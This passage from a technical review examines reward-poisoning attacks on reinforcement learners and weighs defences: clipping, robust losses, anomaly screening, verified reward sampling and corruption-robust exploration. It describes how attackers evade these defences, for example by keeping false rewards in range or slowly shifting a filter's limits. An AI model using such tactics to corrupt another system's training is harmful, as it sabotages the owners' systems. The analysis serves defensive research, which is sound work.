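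The robustness result also depends on the learner. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that withstands the attack to show that an environment isn't attackable by their definition. They use LSVI-UCB, which fits the weights by a form of least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty, but they make its regularisation (a pull towards small weights) grow during training. If this learner follows the target most of the time and the total corruption is small, it gets accurate estimates for the target's actions and for any action whose features are a combination of those actions' features. If it kept choosing the target's actions, its estimates would yield a solution to the program with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible when ε* is negative.

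Another no-regret learner may not resist the attack. UCB1 would ignore the single feature in the example and keep a separate average reward for each action, so an attacker could mislead it with as little corruption as in the ordinary two-armed bandit. Robustness therefore depends on both the environment and whether the learner uses its features.

The program also covers earlier results. If each state-action pair has its own feature and a cap on each change replaces the limit on the weights, the margin becomes positive exactly at the upper threshold for Q-learning, (1 + γ)G/2. In the experiments on the five-state chain, attacks succeeded below that threshold, so it can't be the limit for every kind of attack on Q-learning. For the example in Rangi and colleagues' proof, the program gives a margin of −0.1.

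An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't solve the program directly. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose that he first steer the learner to the target with provisional false rewards, use the resulting data to estimate the values he needs, and then switch to fixed penalties. They prove that the total corruption can grow as slowly as the number of episodes to the power 0.75, times a factor that rises with the number of states and the episode length. The proof assumes a particular type of optimistic learner and a bound on its regret after the switch. If the attacker's version of the test fails, the environment may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

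### Testing the program on control tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL in their experiments, which trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. The attacker wanted the HalfCheetah robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of swinging upright.

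CTRL produces different features each time it runs. For each task, the program classified some of the resulting representations as vulnerable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 of each and attacked learners in them for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's cumulative changes levelled off and whether the learner adopted the behaviour he wanted.

| Task | Vulnerable: changes levelled off | Vulnerable: target behaviour learned | Robust: changes did not level off | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
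|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The program predicted the outcome well, but most of its errors would leave an owner wrongly believing the learner was safe. The attacker got the behaviour he wanted in 7% to 12% of the representations it classified as robust.

The equal numbers of vulnerable and robust cases don't indicate how common either is, because Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ran CTRL until they had enough of both, stopping some runs early and tuning settings by hand. Representations become more alike as CTRL converges, so some of the variety may come from unfinished training. A poor representation could also make the target behaviour hard to learn for reasons unrelated to robustness. Comparing how well unattacked learners perform in the two groups would help rule this out.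 The levelling-off measure is also limited, because a curve over 20,000 episodes isn't enough to determine how the amount of reward corruption needed grows in the long run.

The theorem covers the learned linear representation, not the original task. The researchers acknowledge this when they present it, but their conclusion claims that the program accurately predicts attacks in the original environments. HalfCheetah appears in both groups in their results, which suggests that the label is not a fact about the task. Someone who trains an ordinary deep learner on HalfCheetah therefore can't tell from these results which group applies. The learner's network also changes its features during training, but the theorem assumes fixed features.

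### Robust against one target

Intrinsic robustness is always relative to a particular target policy. An untargeted attacker, like the one in Xu and colleagues' main experiments, needs only one poor policy that they can force on the learner with little reward corruption.

The example with a single feature becomes vulnerable in this sense if the learner has a third action, C, with a feature of its own. Let the features be (0.5, 0) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 0.1) for C, with true weights of 0.8 and 0.5. The rewards for A and B are 0.4 and 0.8 as before, and the reward for C is 0.05. The environment is still robust against an attacker who wants A. But an attacker can force C, which is much worse than A, by corrupting only a small share of rewards. He makes the first weight appear to be −1, so that the rewards for A and B appear to be −0.5 and −1, while C's reward stays at 0.05.

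Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their program to an attacker who accepts several actions in each state, as long as all the policies he would accept reach the same states. Otherwise, he has to solve the program separately for each policy. Ten states with two actions each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, deterministic policies, even if the choice of action doesn't depend on the step of the episode. An owner who wants to rule out every attack that needs little corruption has to check all the harmful policies, while the attacker can stop at the first one that works.

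## Do reward clipping, robust losses and anomaly screening stop the attack?

An owner can rarely choose an environment that resists poisoning, but can try to limit the effect of corrupted rewards. The owner can clip rewards to a fixed range, train the learner with a robust loss that gives extreme values little influence, or screen out rewards that look wrong. Action evasion and action inducing should be vulnerable to these measures because they rely on a few large penalties. Clipping would probably stop them in some tasks. Robust losses offer much less protection, and screening works well only if the owner has information about the true rewards that the attacker can't alter.

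These judgements rest mostly on calculation and on tests against other attacks. Xu and colleagues do not report testing any defence against their two attacks, and a search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such tests either.

### Clipping rewards to their true range

Clipping sets a lower and an upper limit and moves any reward outside them to the nearer limit. It takes almost no computing time, and the published attacks look like an easy target for it. Xu and colleagues let the attacker change a single reward by several times the range of the average reward per step:

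| Task | Largest change to one reward (B) | Range of average reward per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| MountainCar | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Acrobot | 4 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 42 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Hopper | 25 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Swimmer | 0.8 | 0.12 | 6.7 |

In tasks with discrete actions, they also varied the size of the penalty without limiting the number of alterations. Small penalties did little harm. Larger ones did more, until further increases made hardly any difference. A defence that shrinks the penalty should therefore weaken the attack.

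In CartPole, where every honest reward is 1, the attacker subtracts 5 for each push left. If the owner clips rewards to between 0 and 1, the resulting −4 becomes 0, so the penalty shrinks from 5 to 1. A policy that balances the pole for 500 steps pushes left about 250 times and now scores about 250. Always pushing right still scores about 10, so balancing is the best policy again and the attack fails.

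Knowing the task well wouldn't help this attacker much. Suppose he penalises whatever push a skilled policy would make in each state. A learner that copied the skilled policy exactly would score 0. But a learner that balanced the pole while making the opposite push on 11 of the 500 steps would score 11, more than it would get for letting the pole fall.

By the same reasoning, clipping at 0 limits the damage in any task where honest rewards are never negative. Let V* be the true value of the best policy, and let f be the share of its reward that it earns while taking penalised actions. After clipping, this policy still scores at least (1 − f)V* under the false rewards. An efficient learner finds a policy that scores about as well or better under those rewards. Because the attacker only subtracts reward, that policy's true score is at least as high as its false score, so it is also at least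 about (1 − f)V*.

In CartPole, f is about one half, which guarantees about 250 points. In a task with four actions and evenly spread rewards, a random reference policy agrees with the best policy about a quarter of the time. The learner then keeps at least 75% of its score under action evasion, but may keep only 25% under action inducing, which penalises the three actions the reference policy does not choose.

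The guarantee can be useless in the robot tasks. An action in Hopper consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, and action evasion penalised every action within a distance of 2 from the reference action. That covers about half of the possible actions if the reference action is in a corner of the range, and all of them if it is in the middle, so f could be close to 1. Clipping at 0 would still remove the large negative rewards that encourage the robot to fall over quickly, but the remaining rewards might give it little incentive to hop.

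In MountainCar, clipping stops the published attacks. Every uncorrupted reward is −1, so if the owner clips rewards to between −1 and 0, penalties have no effect. The attacker can still turn a −1 into a 0, but the best policy scores about −100. To make staying in the valley for 200 steps score higher than that, the attacker would have to change more than 100 rewards per episode, over half the total, for as long as training lasts.

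### When clipping fails

Clipping can stop the attack only if the limits are tight. People who train agents to play video games often clip rewards to between −1 and 1. In CartPole, those limits would still allow a penalty of 2 for each push left, which changes its reward from 1 to −1. The balancing policy would gain 250 points from its pushes right and lose 250 from its pushes left, so it would score 0, which is 10 points less than a policy that lets the pole fall.

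Tight limits are impractical if honest rewards vary widely. In LunarLander, a crash loses 100 points and a safe landing earns 100, while most steps add or subtract only a few points. Limits wide enough to preserve those two rewards would let through the attacker's changes of 4. Narrow limits would stop larger changes, but they would also make the penalty for a crash about the same as the penalty for a slightly clumsy manoeuvre.

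The owner also may not know the reward range before training. A running robot's reward depends on its speed, and nobody knows in advance how fast it will learn to run. An upper limit that is too low removes the incentive to go faster. Clipping is safest in tasks like CartPole and MountainCar, where the range is known because the reward is the same at every step, but an owner who knows the reward that precisely could compute it without an outside source that someone could tamper with.

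Finally, the false rewards may stay within the honest range. In the corridor, reaching the bottom square earns 1 and every other move earns 0. Clipping rewards to between 0 and 1 defeats an attacker who subtracts 0.5 from each downward move, because walking down from the middle square still earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while walking up earns 0. But the attacker could instead report 0, an ordinary reward in this task, for reaching the bottom. Walking down would then earn nothing, and even a tiny honest reward at the top would draw the learner there.

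The bandit attack in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, which needs only on the order of log T false rewards, also stays within the true reward range because it reports a reward of 0 for every arm except the target.

### Huber losses, trimming and medians

A learner usually fits its estimates by minimising squared errors, so a reward ten times as far from the current estimate pulls on it ten times as hard. Robust methods limit this pull. The Huber loss of an error e, with threshold k, is

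e²/2 if |e| ≤ k, and k(|e| − k/2) otherwise.

Beyond the threshold, the loss grows linearly and the pull stays constant at k. Trimming removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. A median depends only on which value is in the middle, so the size of extreme values doesn't affect it.

These methods work when false values are a minority of the data behind each estimate. Suppose an action's true reward is always 1, and the attacker replaces it with −4 in some share of the learner's attempts. The table gives the resulting reward estimates. The Huber threshold is 1, and trimming removes the top and bottom 10% of values.

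| Share of the action's rewards that are false | Mean | Trimmed mean | Huber estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 40% | −1.00 | −0.88 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 60% | −2.00 | −2.13 | −3.33 | −4 |
| 100% | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4 |

Action evasion and action inducing alter the reward every time the learner takes a penalised action, as long as the budget lasts. At a corruption rate of 1%, 800 of 80,000 training steps may carry false rewards, and these may be all the learner's attempts at that action. That puts the learner in the bottom row, where all the methods give the same wrong answer. If the attacker spread the same number of alterations evenly over all actions, the learner would be in the top row, and any of the three methods would protect it.

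In the slightly less extreme case of the two-armed bandit, the attacker altered at most about 0.17% of all rewards, but these made up 60% of arm A's rewards. The median of A's rewards would therefore be 0, when it would be 1 without the attack.

Robust methods can also mislead a learner that is not under attack. Reinforcement learners are supposed to maximise expected reward, and rare large rewards can be an important part of it. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 on 40% of attempts and 0 otherwise has a mean reward of 4 but a median of 0. A learner that compared medians would prefer an action that always gives 1.

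The top and bottom rows are harder to tell apart for a deep learner, because its network fits one function to data from all states and actions. If 1% of the rewards in a batch are false, a robust loss reduces their influence on the whole network. How much this helps depends on how the network generalises. If it can represent the penalised actions separately, it can fit their false rewards without changing its other estimates.

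### Filtering a batch of experience

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a more elaborate robust method, filtered policy gradient, which modifies natural policy gradient. In the standard method, the learner collects a batch of experience with its current policy and estimates the value of each action it tried. It then fits a linear regression to these estimates and uses the result to improve the policy. Filtered policy gradient replaces the ordinary regression with SEVER, an existing algorithm for fitting data that may contain outliers.

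SEVER first fits the regression to all the data and computes the strength and direction of each data point's pull on the fitted weights. It then finds the direction in which these pulls vary most and scores each point by its pull along that direction. If the average score is small enough, it stops. Otherwise, it picks a random cut-off below the highest score, discards the points that score above it, and fits the regression again.

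Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who can change both rewards and transitions by any amount in a fraction ε of the training episodes. They prove that filtered policy gradient finds a policy whose shortfall in value is of order ε^(1/4), and that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below ε/(2(1 − γ)) in every environment, where γ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.05, while the maximum value is 10.

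The paper also shows that if the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, as clipping to that range would ensure, natural policy gradient has a shortfall of order √ε without any filter. But the constants are too large for this result to be useful in practice. For a tabular environment with two actions, good coverage, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 45 before any further constants, more than four times the maximum value of 10. It falls below 10 only if the attacker corrupts fewer than about 0.05% of episodes.

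These guarantees assume that the learner can start episodes from a broad selection of states and actions, including every action in the states that a good policy visits. Such a learner never stops collecting evidence about good actions, so an attacker with 1% of the episodes can't falsify most of it. An ordinary learner has this coverage only if its own exploration provides it, so the guarantees are consistent with the claim that efficient exploration lets an attacker mislead a learner with little corruption.

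Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that filtered policy gradient doesn't handle exploration. They analyse a version that adds bonuses for rarely visited states and actions, but its guarantee is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% would only cut ε^(1/7) from 0.52 to 0.27.

Without such coverage, the filter can miss an attack entirely. Suppose a learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, and the attacker reports a reward of −4 every time the learner tries a particular action. The regression fits these points perfectly, so their gradients are zero. Their outlier scores are therefore also zero, which gives SEVER no basis for discarding them.

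The defence also looks stronger when corruption is counted in episodes rather than steps. If Hopper episodes ran for their full 1,000 steps, an attacker who altered ten rewards in each would corrupt 1% of the steps but 100% of the episodes.

The experiments tested a neural version of the method, built on a policy-based algorithm called TRPO, in six simulated robot tasks with three runs each. In 1% of episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of every reward and multiplied it by a factor between 1 and 64, choosing the most harmful factor. Plain TRPO failed in all six tasks, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO without an attack. In HalfCheetah, with a factor of 100, plain TRPO learned to run backwards, while the filtered version still ran forwards.

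Xu and colleagues object that reversing signs is a weak attack, and that withstanding it can create a false sense of security. Sign reversal was ineffective in their own test, but they didn't also multiply the rewards, as the attack that made TRPO fail did. A stronger reason for their objection is that multiplied rewards are easy to spot because of their size. The filter caught a larger share of them as the factor increased. In Humanoid, the hardest of the six tasks, TRPO learned well without a filter when the factor was 4 or less.

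In Hopper, a penalty of 25 turns a typical good reward of 3.5 into −21.5, which is like flipping its sign and multiplying it by about 6. That multiplier is near the lower end of the range tested, where the filter has a weaker signal to detect. The penalties also fall on particular actions instead of whole episodes. Testing filtered policy gradient against action evasion would therefore be informative, because the filter might or might not stop the attack.

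### Learning a model of the noise

A learner can also estimate how rewards get distorted and correct for it, instead of reducing the influence of suspicious rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) describes the distortion with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of observing each possible reward for each true reward. For example, if a true reward of 1 shows up as 0 in 20% of cases, the learner can allow for this when it sees a 0. The learner estimates the table by comparing repeated observations of the same state and action to predict the true reward.

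*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into equal intervals. It also covers distortions strong enough to change which policy looks best.

Both models assume that the distortion depends on the true reward, but action evasion makes it depend on the action. In CartPole, every true reward is 1, but the learner always observes −4 after a penalised push and 1 after any other. Repeated observations of the penalised push all agree, so the learner would conclude that −4 is its true reward and that there is no noise to correct. Like a median, a learned noise model needs some correct observations for each action.

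### Screening for unusual rewards

The defence that most resembles a practical screening system comes from wireless networking. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026), a soft actor-critic learner controls a transmitter and a panel of small elements that reflect radio signals towards the users. Its reward is mainly the users' total data rate. An attacker who knows the environment and the learning algorithm waits until the learner is doing well, then either reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1.

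The defence first collects ten honest rewards and computes their mean and standard deviation. It clips each later reward to between −2 and 2 and accepts it only if it lies within a set number of standard deviations (two by default) of the running mean. Otherwise, the learner discards the whole experience. Accepted rewards update the mean and standard deviation, so the filter can follow gradual changes.

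Tashman and Cherkaoui averaged ten runs of each experiment. Under the sign-reversal attack, the learner settled on a poor policy without the defence and kept a higher, steadier data rate with it. They present these results as curves without exact figures. They also show that scaling rewards down can do more damage than reversing them, but they don't show the defence working against scaling. Their suggestion that the defence should handle many kinds of manipulation is therefore untested.

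Scaling a reward is harder to catch than reversing its sign. Suppose honest rewards have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the filter accepts anything between 0.9 and 2.1. It would reject a reward of 1.5 that was reversed to −1.5, but accept one that was multiplied by 0.7 to give 1.05. The accepted reward slightly lowers the running mean, so a patient attacker can shift the accepted range downwards and make larger changes later.

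The filter would probably reject the penalties of 25 in Hopper. An attacker would have to use smaller penalties to get past it, and those may be too weak to change which policy is best. The filter thus acts like clipping with moving limits. But it needs uncorrupted rewards at the start, while action evasion begins with the first training step. It may also reject real improvement, because a robot that has only ever fallen over earns small rewards and its first good run can look like an anomaly.

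Discarding the whole experience can also deprive the learner of information it needs. In CartPole, every honest reward is 1, so a filter that removed experiences with any other reward would catch every penalty. But it would also delete the record of what happened to the pole after each penalised push. The learner would have no direct evidence of what those pushes do, which is close to what the attacker wanted. It would be better to keep the experience and replace the suspicious reward with a trusted estimate, if the owner has one.

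A filter that uses only the rewards also can't detect an attacker who corrupts them consistently. As in the two-armed bandit, the false rewards are identical to honest rewards from a different environment, so more data wouldn't help. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* acknowledges the same limit for its own method when true rewards are random.

The owner needs to know something about the true rewards in advance to detect a consistent attack. In a robot task, for instance, two nearly identical movements from the same position should earn nearly identical rewards. Action evasion breaks this pattern at the edge of the penalised region, where the reward drops by 25. The owner could look for such jumps, but the attacker could then make the penalty grow gradually with distance, as Xu and Singh's adaptive target attack already does.

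### Comparing environments or reward sources

Bouhaddi and Adi (2023), in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for evidence by comparing environments. Their learner trains in several versions of a task with different transition probabilities. It computes a Q function for each version, averages these functions with weights that reflect how often it trains in each version, and picks the action with the highest average.

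Averaging over versions makes an attack on one of them harder, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can make large changes. Suppose there are five equally weighted versions, and in each the good action is worth 10 and a bad one 5. If the attacker makes the good action appear to be worth −20 in one version, its average falls to (4 × 10 − 20)/5 = 4, and the learner picks the bad action. The attacker has to lower the value by more than 25 in that version, while a reduction of more than 5 would mislead a learner trained only on that version. The median over the five versions would still be 10. Medians help here because the false values are confined to one version, rather than making up all the evidence about an action.

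To detect an attack, Bouhaddi and Adi compare the variance of the observed rewards across environments with the variance they would expect from untampered rewards. If the ratio of observed to expected variance exceeds a threshold, they conclude that someone has tampered with the rewards. They reason that an attacker can't poison every environment without being noticed, so the attack will make rewards vary more across environments.

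This assumption is doubtful for an attacker who sits between the environment and the learner. Action evasion requires no knowledge of the transitions, so he could apply the same rule in every version. If he lowered the rewards by the same amount everywhere, the variance across environments wouldn't change. The test also requires the owner to know what uncorrupted rewards to expect in each environment. An owner who knew that could compare the average rewards with the expected ones and detect the uniform reduction that the variance test misses.

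The paper's introduction mentions experiments that support the method, but the paper doesn't present any. According to Tashman and Cherkaoui, Bouhaddi and Adi proposed multi-environment training and variance-based detection again in a 2024 paper, *When Rewards Deceive*. Tashman and Cherkaoui rate the computing needs of this approach as high and those of their own filter as minimal.

A more direct comparison uses a second source of rewards for the same experience, such as another human rater or a separate sensor. This works if the attacker controls only one of the sources and the owner measures disagreement separately for each action. Suppose two honest raters give a thumbs up or down and disagree on 20% of cases. An attacker who reverses 1% of one rater's judgements raises the overall disagreement to only 20.6%, which is easy to miss. But if he reverses all of that rater's judgements of one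 action, the raters will disagree about that action 80% of the time. Concentrating the corruption on one action defeats medians, but it makes the attack easier to detect with this comparison.

### Checking a sample of rewards

The owner may be able to get a trustworthy reward only occasionally, for example by auditing a rating or sending a measurement over a secure channel. Checking a random sample this way is often enough to reveal an attack. If 1% of rewards are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the million-step bandit example, where at most about 0.17% are false, the same chance would take about 1,800 checks. Checking only arm A would take far fewer, because 60% of its payoffs are false and four checks would have a 97% chance of catching one.

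A learner can also use verified rewards to protect itself without identifying the attack. It could try both arms at the start, choose the one with the higher average verified payoff, and pull only that arm from then on. False rewards could not then influence its choice. If the true average payoffs were 0.9 and 0.5, 87 verified pulls of each arm would reduce the chance of a wrong choice to at most one in a million. The learner would verify 174 rewards out of a million, about a tenth of the number the attacker might have to falsify to mislead UCB1.

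*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* proves a general version of this result. Its learners aren't given the gap between the arms, so they choose during training when to request a verified reward. One learner tries the arms until it has enough evidence to commit to one, and another works like UCB. On average, order log T verified rewards are enough to restore regret of order log T, no matter how much the attacker changes the unverified rewards. The paper also proves that, up to a constant factor, no learner can achieve this regret with fewer verified rewards.

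A strict limit on the number of checks weakens the protection. If the limit grows more slowly than the length of training and nothing limits the attacker, the learner can't fully recover, presumably because a few unlucky runs need many more checks than average. If the attacker's total corruption is also limited, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, is at most the smaller of that total and T/√M, where T is the number of training steps and M is the number of checks allowed. With a million steps and 10,000 checks, T/√M is 10,000, or 0.01 per step. The guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses his changes before he sees which arm the learner pulls. The paper leaves open the case of an attacker who sees each action first, as in action evasion.

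These results cover bandits, where the learner has to verify only a handful of actions. A deep reinforcement learner may never visit the same state twice, so its network would have to generalise from each verified reward to similar situations. The bandit results do suggest checking the rewards of actions that the learner is about to abandon, since the attacker's false rewards are concentrated there. Proven defences for reinforcement learning in larger environments, such as the one in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), are often designed for learners that train on recorded data. An owner can inspect such data before training starts, whereas an online learner has to decide which rewards to check while the attacker is already influencing what it tries next.

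## Can a learner explore so that corrupted rewards do not mislead it?

An owner who has no trusted rewards to check can still change how the learner explores, as Xu and colleagues suggest in a short discussion at the end of their paper. They argue that a vulnerable learner doesn't try the important actions often enough. They propose that an optimistic learner treat possible corruption as extra uncertainty about every action, so that it keeps trying promising actions for longer. In a bandit, this works if the owner knows roughly how many false rewards to expect. It becomes much more demanding when there are many states, and Xu and colleagues leave a version for deep reinforcement learning to future work.

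### Adding corruption to the bonus

Suppose the attacker can alter at most C rewards in the whole run, each by at most 1. If the learner has pulled an arm N times, the false rewards can shift that arm's average by at most C/N. The learner can allow for this by pulling the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / N) + C/N.

The square-root term allows for chance error in the rewards, as in UCB1, and C/N allows for corruption. If the attacker stays within his budget, the best arm's score will very likely stay at or above that arm's true average payoff.

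In the two-armed example, arm A's true mean reward is 0.9 and arm B's is 0.5. Let C be 2,770, the most pulls that UCB1 gave A under attack. To turn every reward from A into a 0, the attacker has to alter nine in ten of them, so his budget lasts about 3,080 pulls. A's average is then 0, but its corruption bonus is 2,770/3,080, or 0.9. The learner therefore rates A at 0.9 or more and keeps pulling it, and uncorrupted rewards gradually raise its average.

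B's score falls as the learner pulls it. Without the square root, the score is 0.5 + 2,770/N, which drops below 0.9 after about 6,900 pulls, and the learner then stays with A. Including the square root raises the number of pulls to about 8,100. If the attacker uses his budget to raise B's payoffs instead, the corruption term accounts for twice as many pulls, about 13,900, which is still only 1.4% of a million steps. With C = 10,000 and honest payoffs from B, the term accounts for about 25,000 pulls.

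The learner makes these extra pulls whether or not anyone attacks. Each pull of B loses 0.4, so 6,900 of them lose about 2,770, which is about C. UCB1 loses at most about 280 on uncorrupted payoffs, so the protection loses roughly ten times as much as ordinary exploration. A successful attack would reduce the learner's total reward by about 400,000. By this arithmetic, the larger bonus is worth having if the chance of an attack is above about 1%, or about 3% for C = 10,000.

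The protection doesn't extend far beyond the amount of corruption the learner allows for. Suppose the learner allows for 2,770 false payoffs, but the attacker turns every payoff from A into a 0 for the whole run. The learner then pulls A only about 6,400 times in a million steps, and the attacker alters about 5,700 payoffs. That is far more than the 400 or so that would be enough against UCB1, but only about twice what the learner allowed for and under 0.6% of all steps.

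The calculation also requires a cap on the size of each change. In the Hopper experiments, an attacker who altered 6,000 rewards by 25 each would change them by 150,000 in total, which the bonus would have to allow for. Clipping rewards can provide the cap if the owner knows the range of uncorrupted rewards.

### The price of robustness

A cleverer rule can't avoid this trade-off. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives a general limit, adapted partly from the threshold that He and colleagues found. If a learner loses a total of R on honest rewards, some attack that changes rewards by a total of order R can make its loss grow in proportion to the length of training. As in the two-armed example, this is because such a learner rarely pulls an arm that looks worse.

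To withstand C false rewards, a learner must therefore lose at least order C when nobody attacks. The enlarged bonus comes close to this minimum. Because the minimum applies to every learning rule, it is the strongest theoretical support, for bandits, for the claim that efficient exploration lets an attacker mislead a learner by corrupting few rewards.

The learner's loss also grows with the number of arms. Wang and colleagues prove this with a bandit in which one of K arms gives a small reward and the others give none. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner pulls the good arm. If that arm's reward is 0.1 and the attacker's budget C is 1,000, he can hide the arm for 10,000 pulls. The learner doesn't know which arm is hidden, so it may have to pull each one that many times, losing 0.1 on almost every step. The total loss is of order KC, which is in the thousands for ten arms.

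Wang and colleagues show that a simple rule achieves the same order. The learner tries the surviving arms in turn and drops an arm only when its average trails the best one by more than

2(√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Its loss is of order KC plus the usual sum of (log T)/g over the worse arms, where g is each arm's gap. Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed widening the confidence intervals in this way, but their stated bound divided C by the gap. In the two-armed example, that would make the corruption term 2.5 times as large.

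### When the learner doesn't know C

An owner rarely knows the attacker's budget, and may leave the learner unprotected by guessing too low or waste training by guessing too high. With C = 400,000, the learner in the two-armed example would pull B on about 38% of a million steps.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid the guess by running several copies of arm elimination, called layers, some fast and some slow. At each step the learner picks a layer at random, choosing fast layers much more often than slow ones. If it uses a slow layer on one step in 1,000 and the attacker corrupts 1,000 steps, that layer encounters about one corrupted step on average, so it can treat its rewards as nearly uncorrupted. When a slow layer drops an arm, all the faster layers drop it too. If a fast layer has wrongly dropped A, it keeps pulling B until a slower layer drops B, which leaves only A.

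This method multiplies the usual loss by the amount of corruption. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents an algorithm, BARBAR, in which corruption adds to the loss instead. BARBAR divides training into longer and longer epochs. In each epoch, it estimates the arms' gaps using only the previous epoch's rewards and pulls an arm with estimated gap g a number of times proportional to 1/g². It never drops an arm permanently, so it pulls an arm again even if false rewards made that arm look bad.

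BARBAR's guarantee has large constants. With the constants in the published rule and a 1% probability of failure, the learner in the two-armed example would pull B about 190,000 times in a million steps, even if no payoffs were corrupted. It would lose about 77,000 in payoff, compared with at most 280 for UCB1. BARBAR explores at a low rate only in much longer runs.

Neither method protects against action evasion, because both rely on random choices that the attacker can't see when he picks his changes. In action evasion, he sees each action first.

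Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm for learning against this stronger attacker. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. It allows for a lot of corruption at first and roughly halves the allowance from phase to phase. This order makes sense because an arm that the learner drops early is gone for the rest of training. A later phase may still drop the best arm by mistake, but only if another surviving arm is nearly as good, so the learner loses less reward.

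This phase elimination has a loss of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm with a loss of order √T on honest rewards can improve on the C² term. Even if all the constants were 1, the KC² term for a two-armed bandit over a million steps would exceed 400,000, the largest possible loss, once C reached about 450. The guarantee would therefore be useless against an attacker who alters more than 0.05% of rewards. In Hopper, action evasion made TD3 fail by altering up to 1% of rewards.

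They also try running many copies with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, while another bandit algorithm learns which copy to use. One version has a better guarantee than phase elimination when C is above T^(4/9). For a million steps, that threshold is about 460, and both guarantees are already nearly useless at that level.

The table gives the order of the loss for two arms with a gap of g, without constants.

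| Learner | Must know C? | Protects if the attacker sees the action first? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with enlarged intervals | Yes | Yes | (log T)/g + C |
| Layered elimination | No | No | (1 + C)(log T)²/g |
| BARBAR | No | No | (log T)²/g + C |
| Phase elimination | No | Yes | √T + C² |

For layered elimination and BARBAR, C also includes changes to the rewards of arms that the learner didn't pull. An attacker who must choose the changes before the learner pulls an arm wastes much of his budget on rewards the learner never sees, so a given C represents a weaker attack than it would if C counted only the pulled arms.

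### From arms to states

Exploring enough to outweigh corruption takes far longer when there are many states, because the attacker could use his whole budget on one action in one state and the learner doesn't know which. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, where the best action in each state leads the others by 0.4, a learner that must try each of the 300 worse actions 6,900 times to allow for a budget of C = 2,770 needs about 2.1 million steps. This rough estimate ignores how an error in one state affects the values of others, but it already exceeds a million-step run.

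Arm elimination has another problem when the environment has states. Suppose the only rewarding path takes ten correct choices between two actions. A learner that picks at random among the actions it hasn't yet eliminated would complete the path, on average, once in 1,024 episodes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that the reward lost through this kind of exploration can grow exponentially with episode length. Its method combines the layers of the bandit method with optimism, which leads the learner towards states that might be valuable.

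Their adversary can corrupt transitions as well as rewards, and the learner doesn't know how many episodes he will corrupt. Let M be that number, S the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length. Ignoring logarithms, the loss is at most

(M + 1) × (√(SAT) + AS(M + S)) × a polynomial in H.

When good and bad actions differ clearly, a term that grows only with log T can replace √(SAT). The bound was the first of its kind to allow corrupted transitions, but it tolerates few corrupted episodes. With 100 states, four actions and a million steps, M√(SAT) reaches T when M, the number of corrupted episodes, is 50. If episodes last ten steps, there are 100,000 in total. An attacker who penalises an action corrupts every episode in which the learner tries it, so M could pass 50 very early in training.

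The same paper extends the method to linear MDPs, where d features describe each state and action. The loss is then at most (M + 1)√(dT)(M + √A + d), again times a polynomial in H. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method can in principle handle infinitely many, but the corruption still multiplies √T.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to make the harm from corruption purely additive in tabular environments. Their learner explores without regard to rewards and estimates the value of every policy in a given set to within ε + Cε², where C now combines corruption of rewards and transitions. For ε = 0.01 and C = 100, the error is at most 0.02, twice what it would be without corruption. However, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the method is computationally inefficient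 and doesn't seem to extend to linear MDPs. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, which is too many to consider.

They also discuss an algorithm by Jin, Jin and colleagues for adversaries who corrupt only rewards. Its guarantee is better than theirs unless the corruption is small. Later work by Wei and Luo also improved on their worst-case guarantee.

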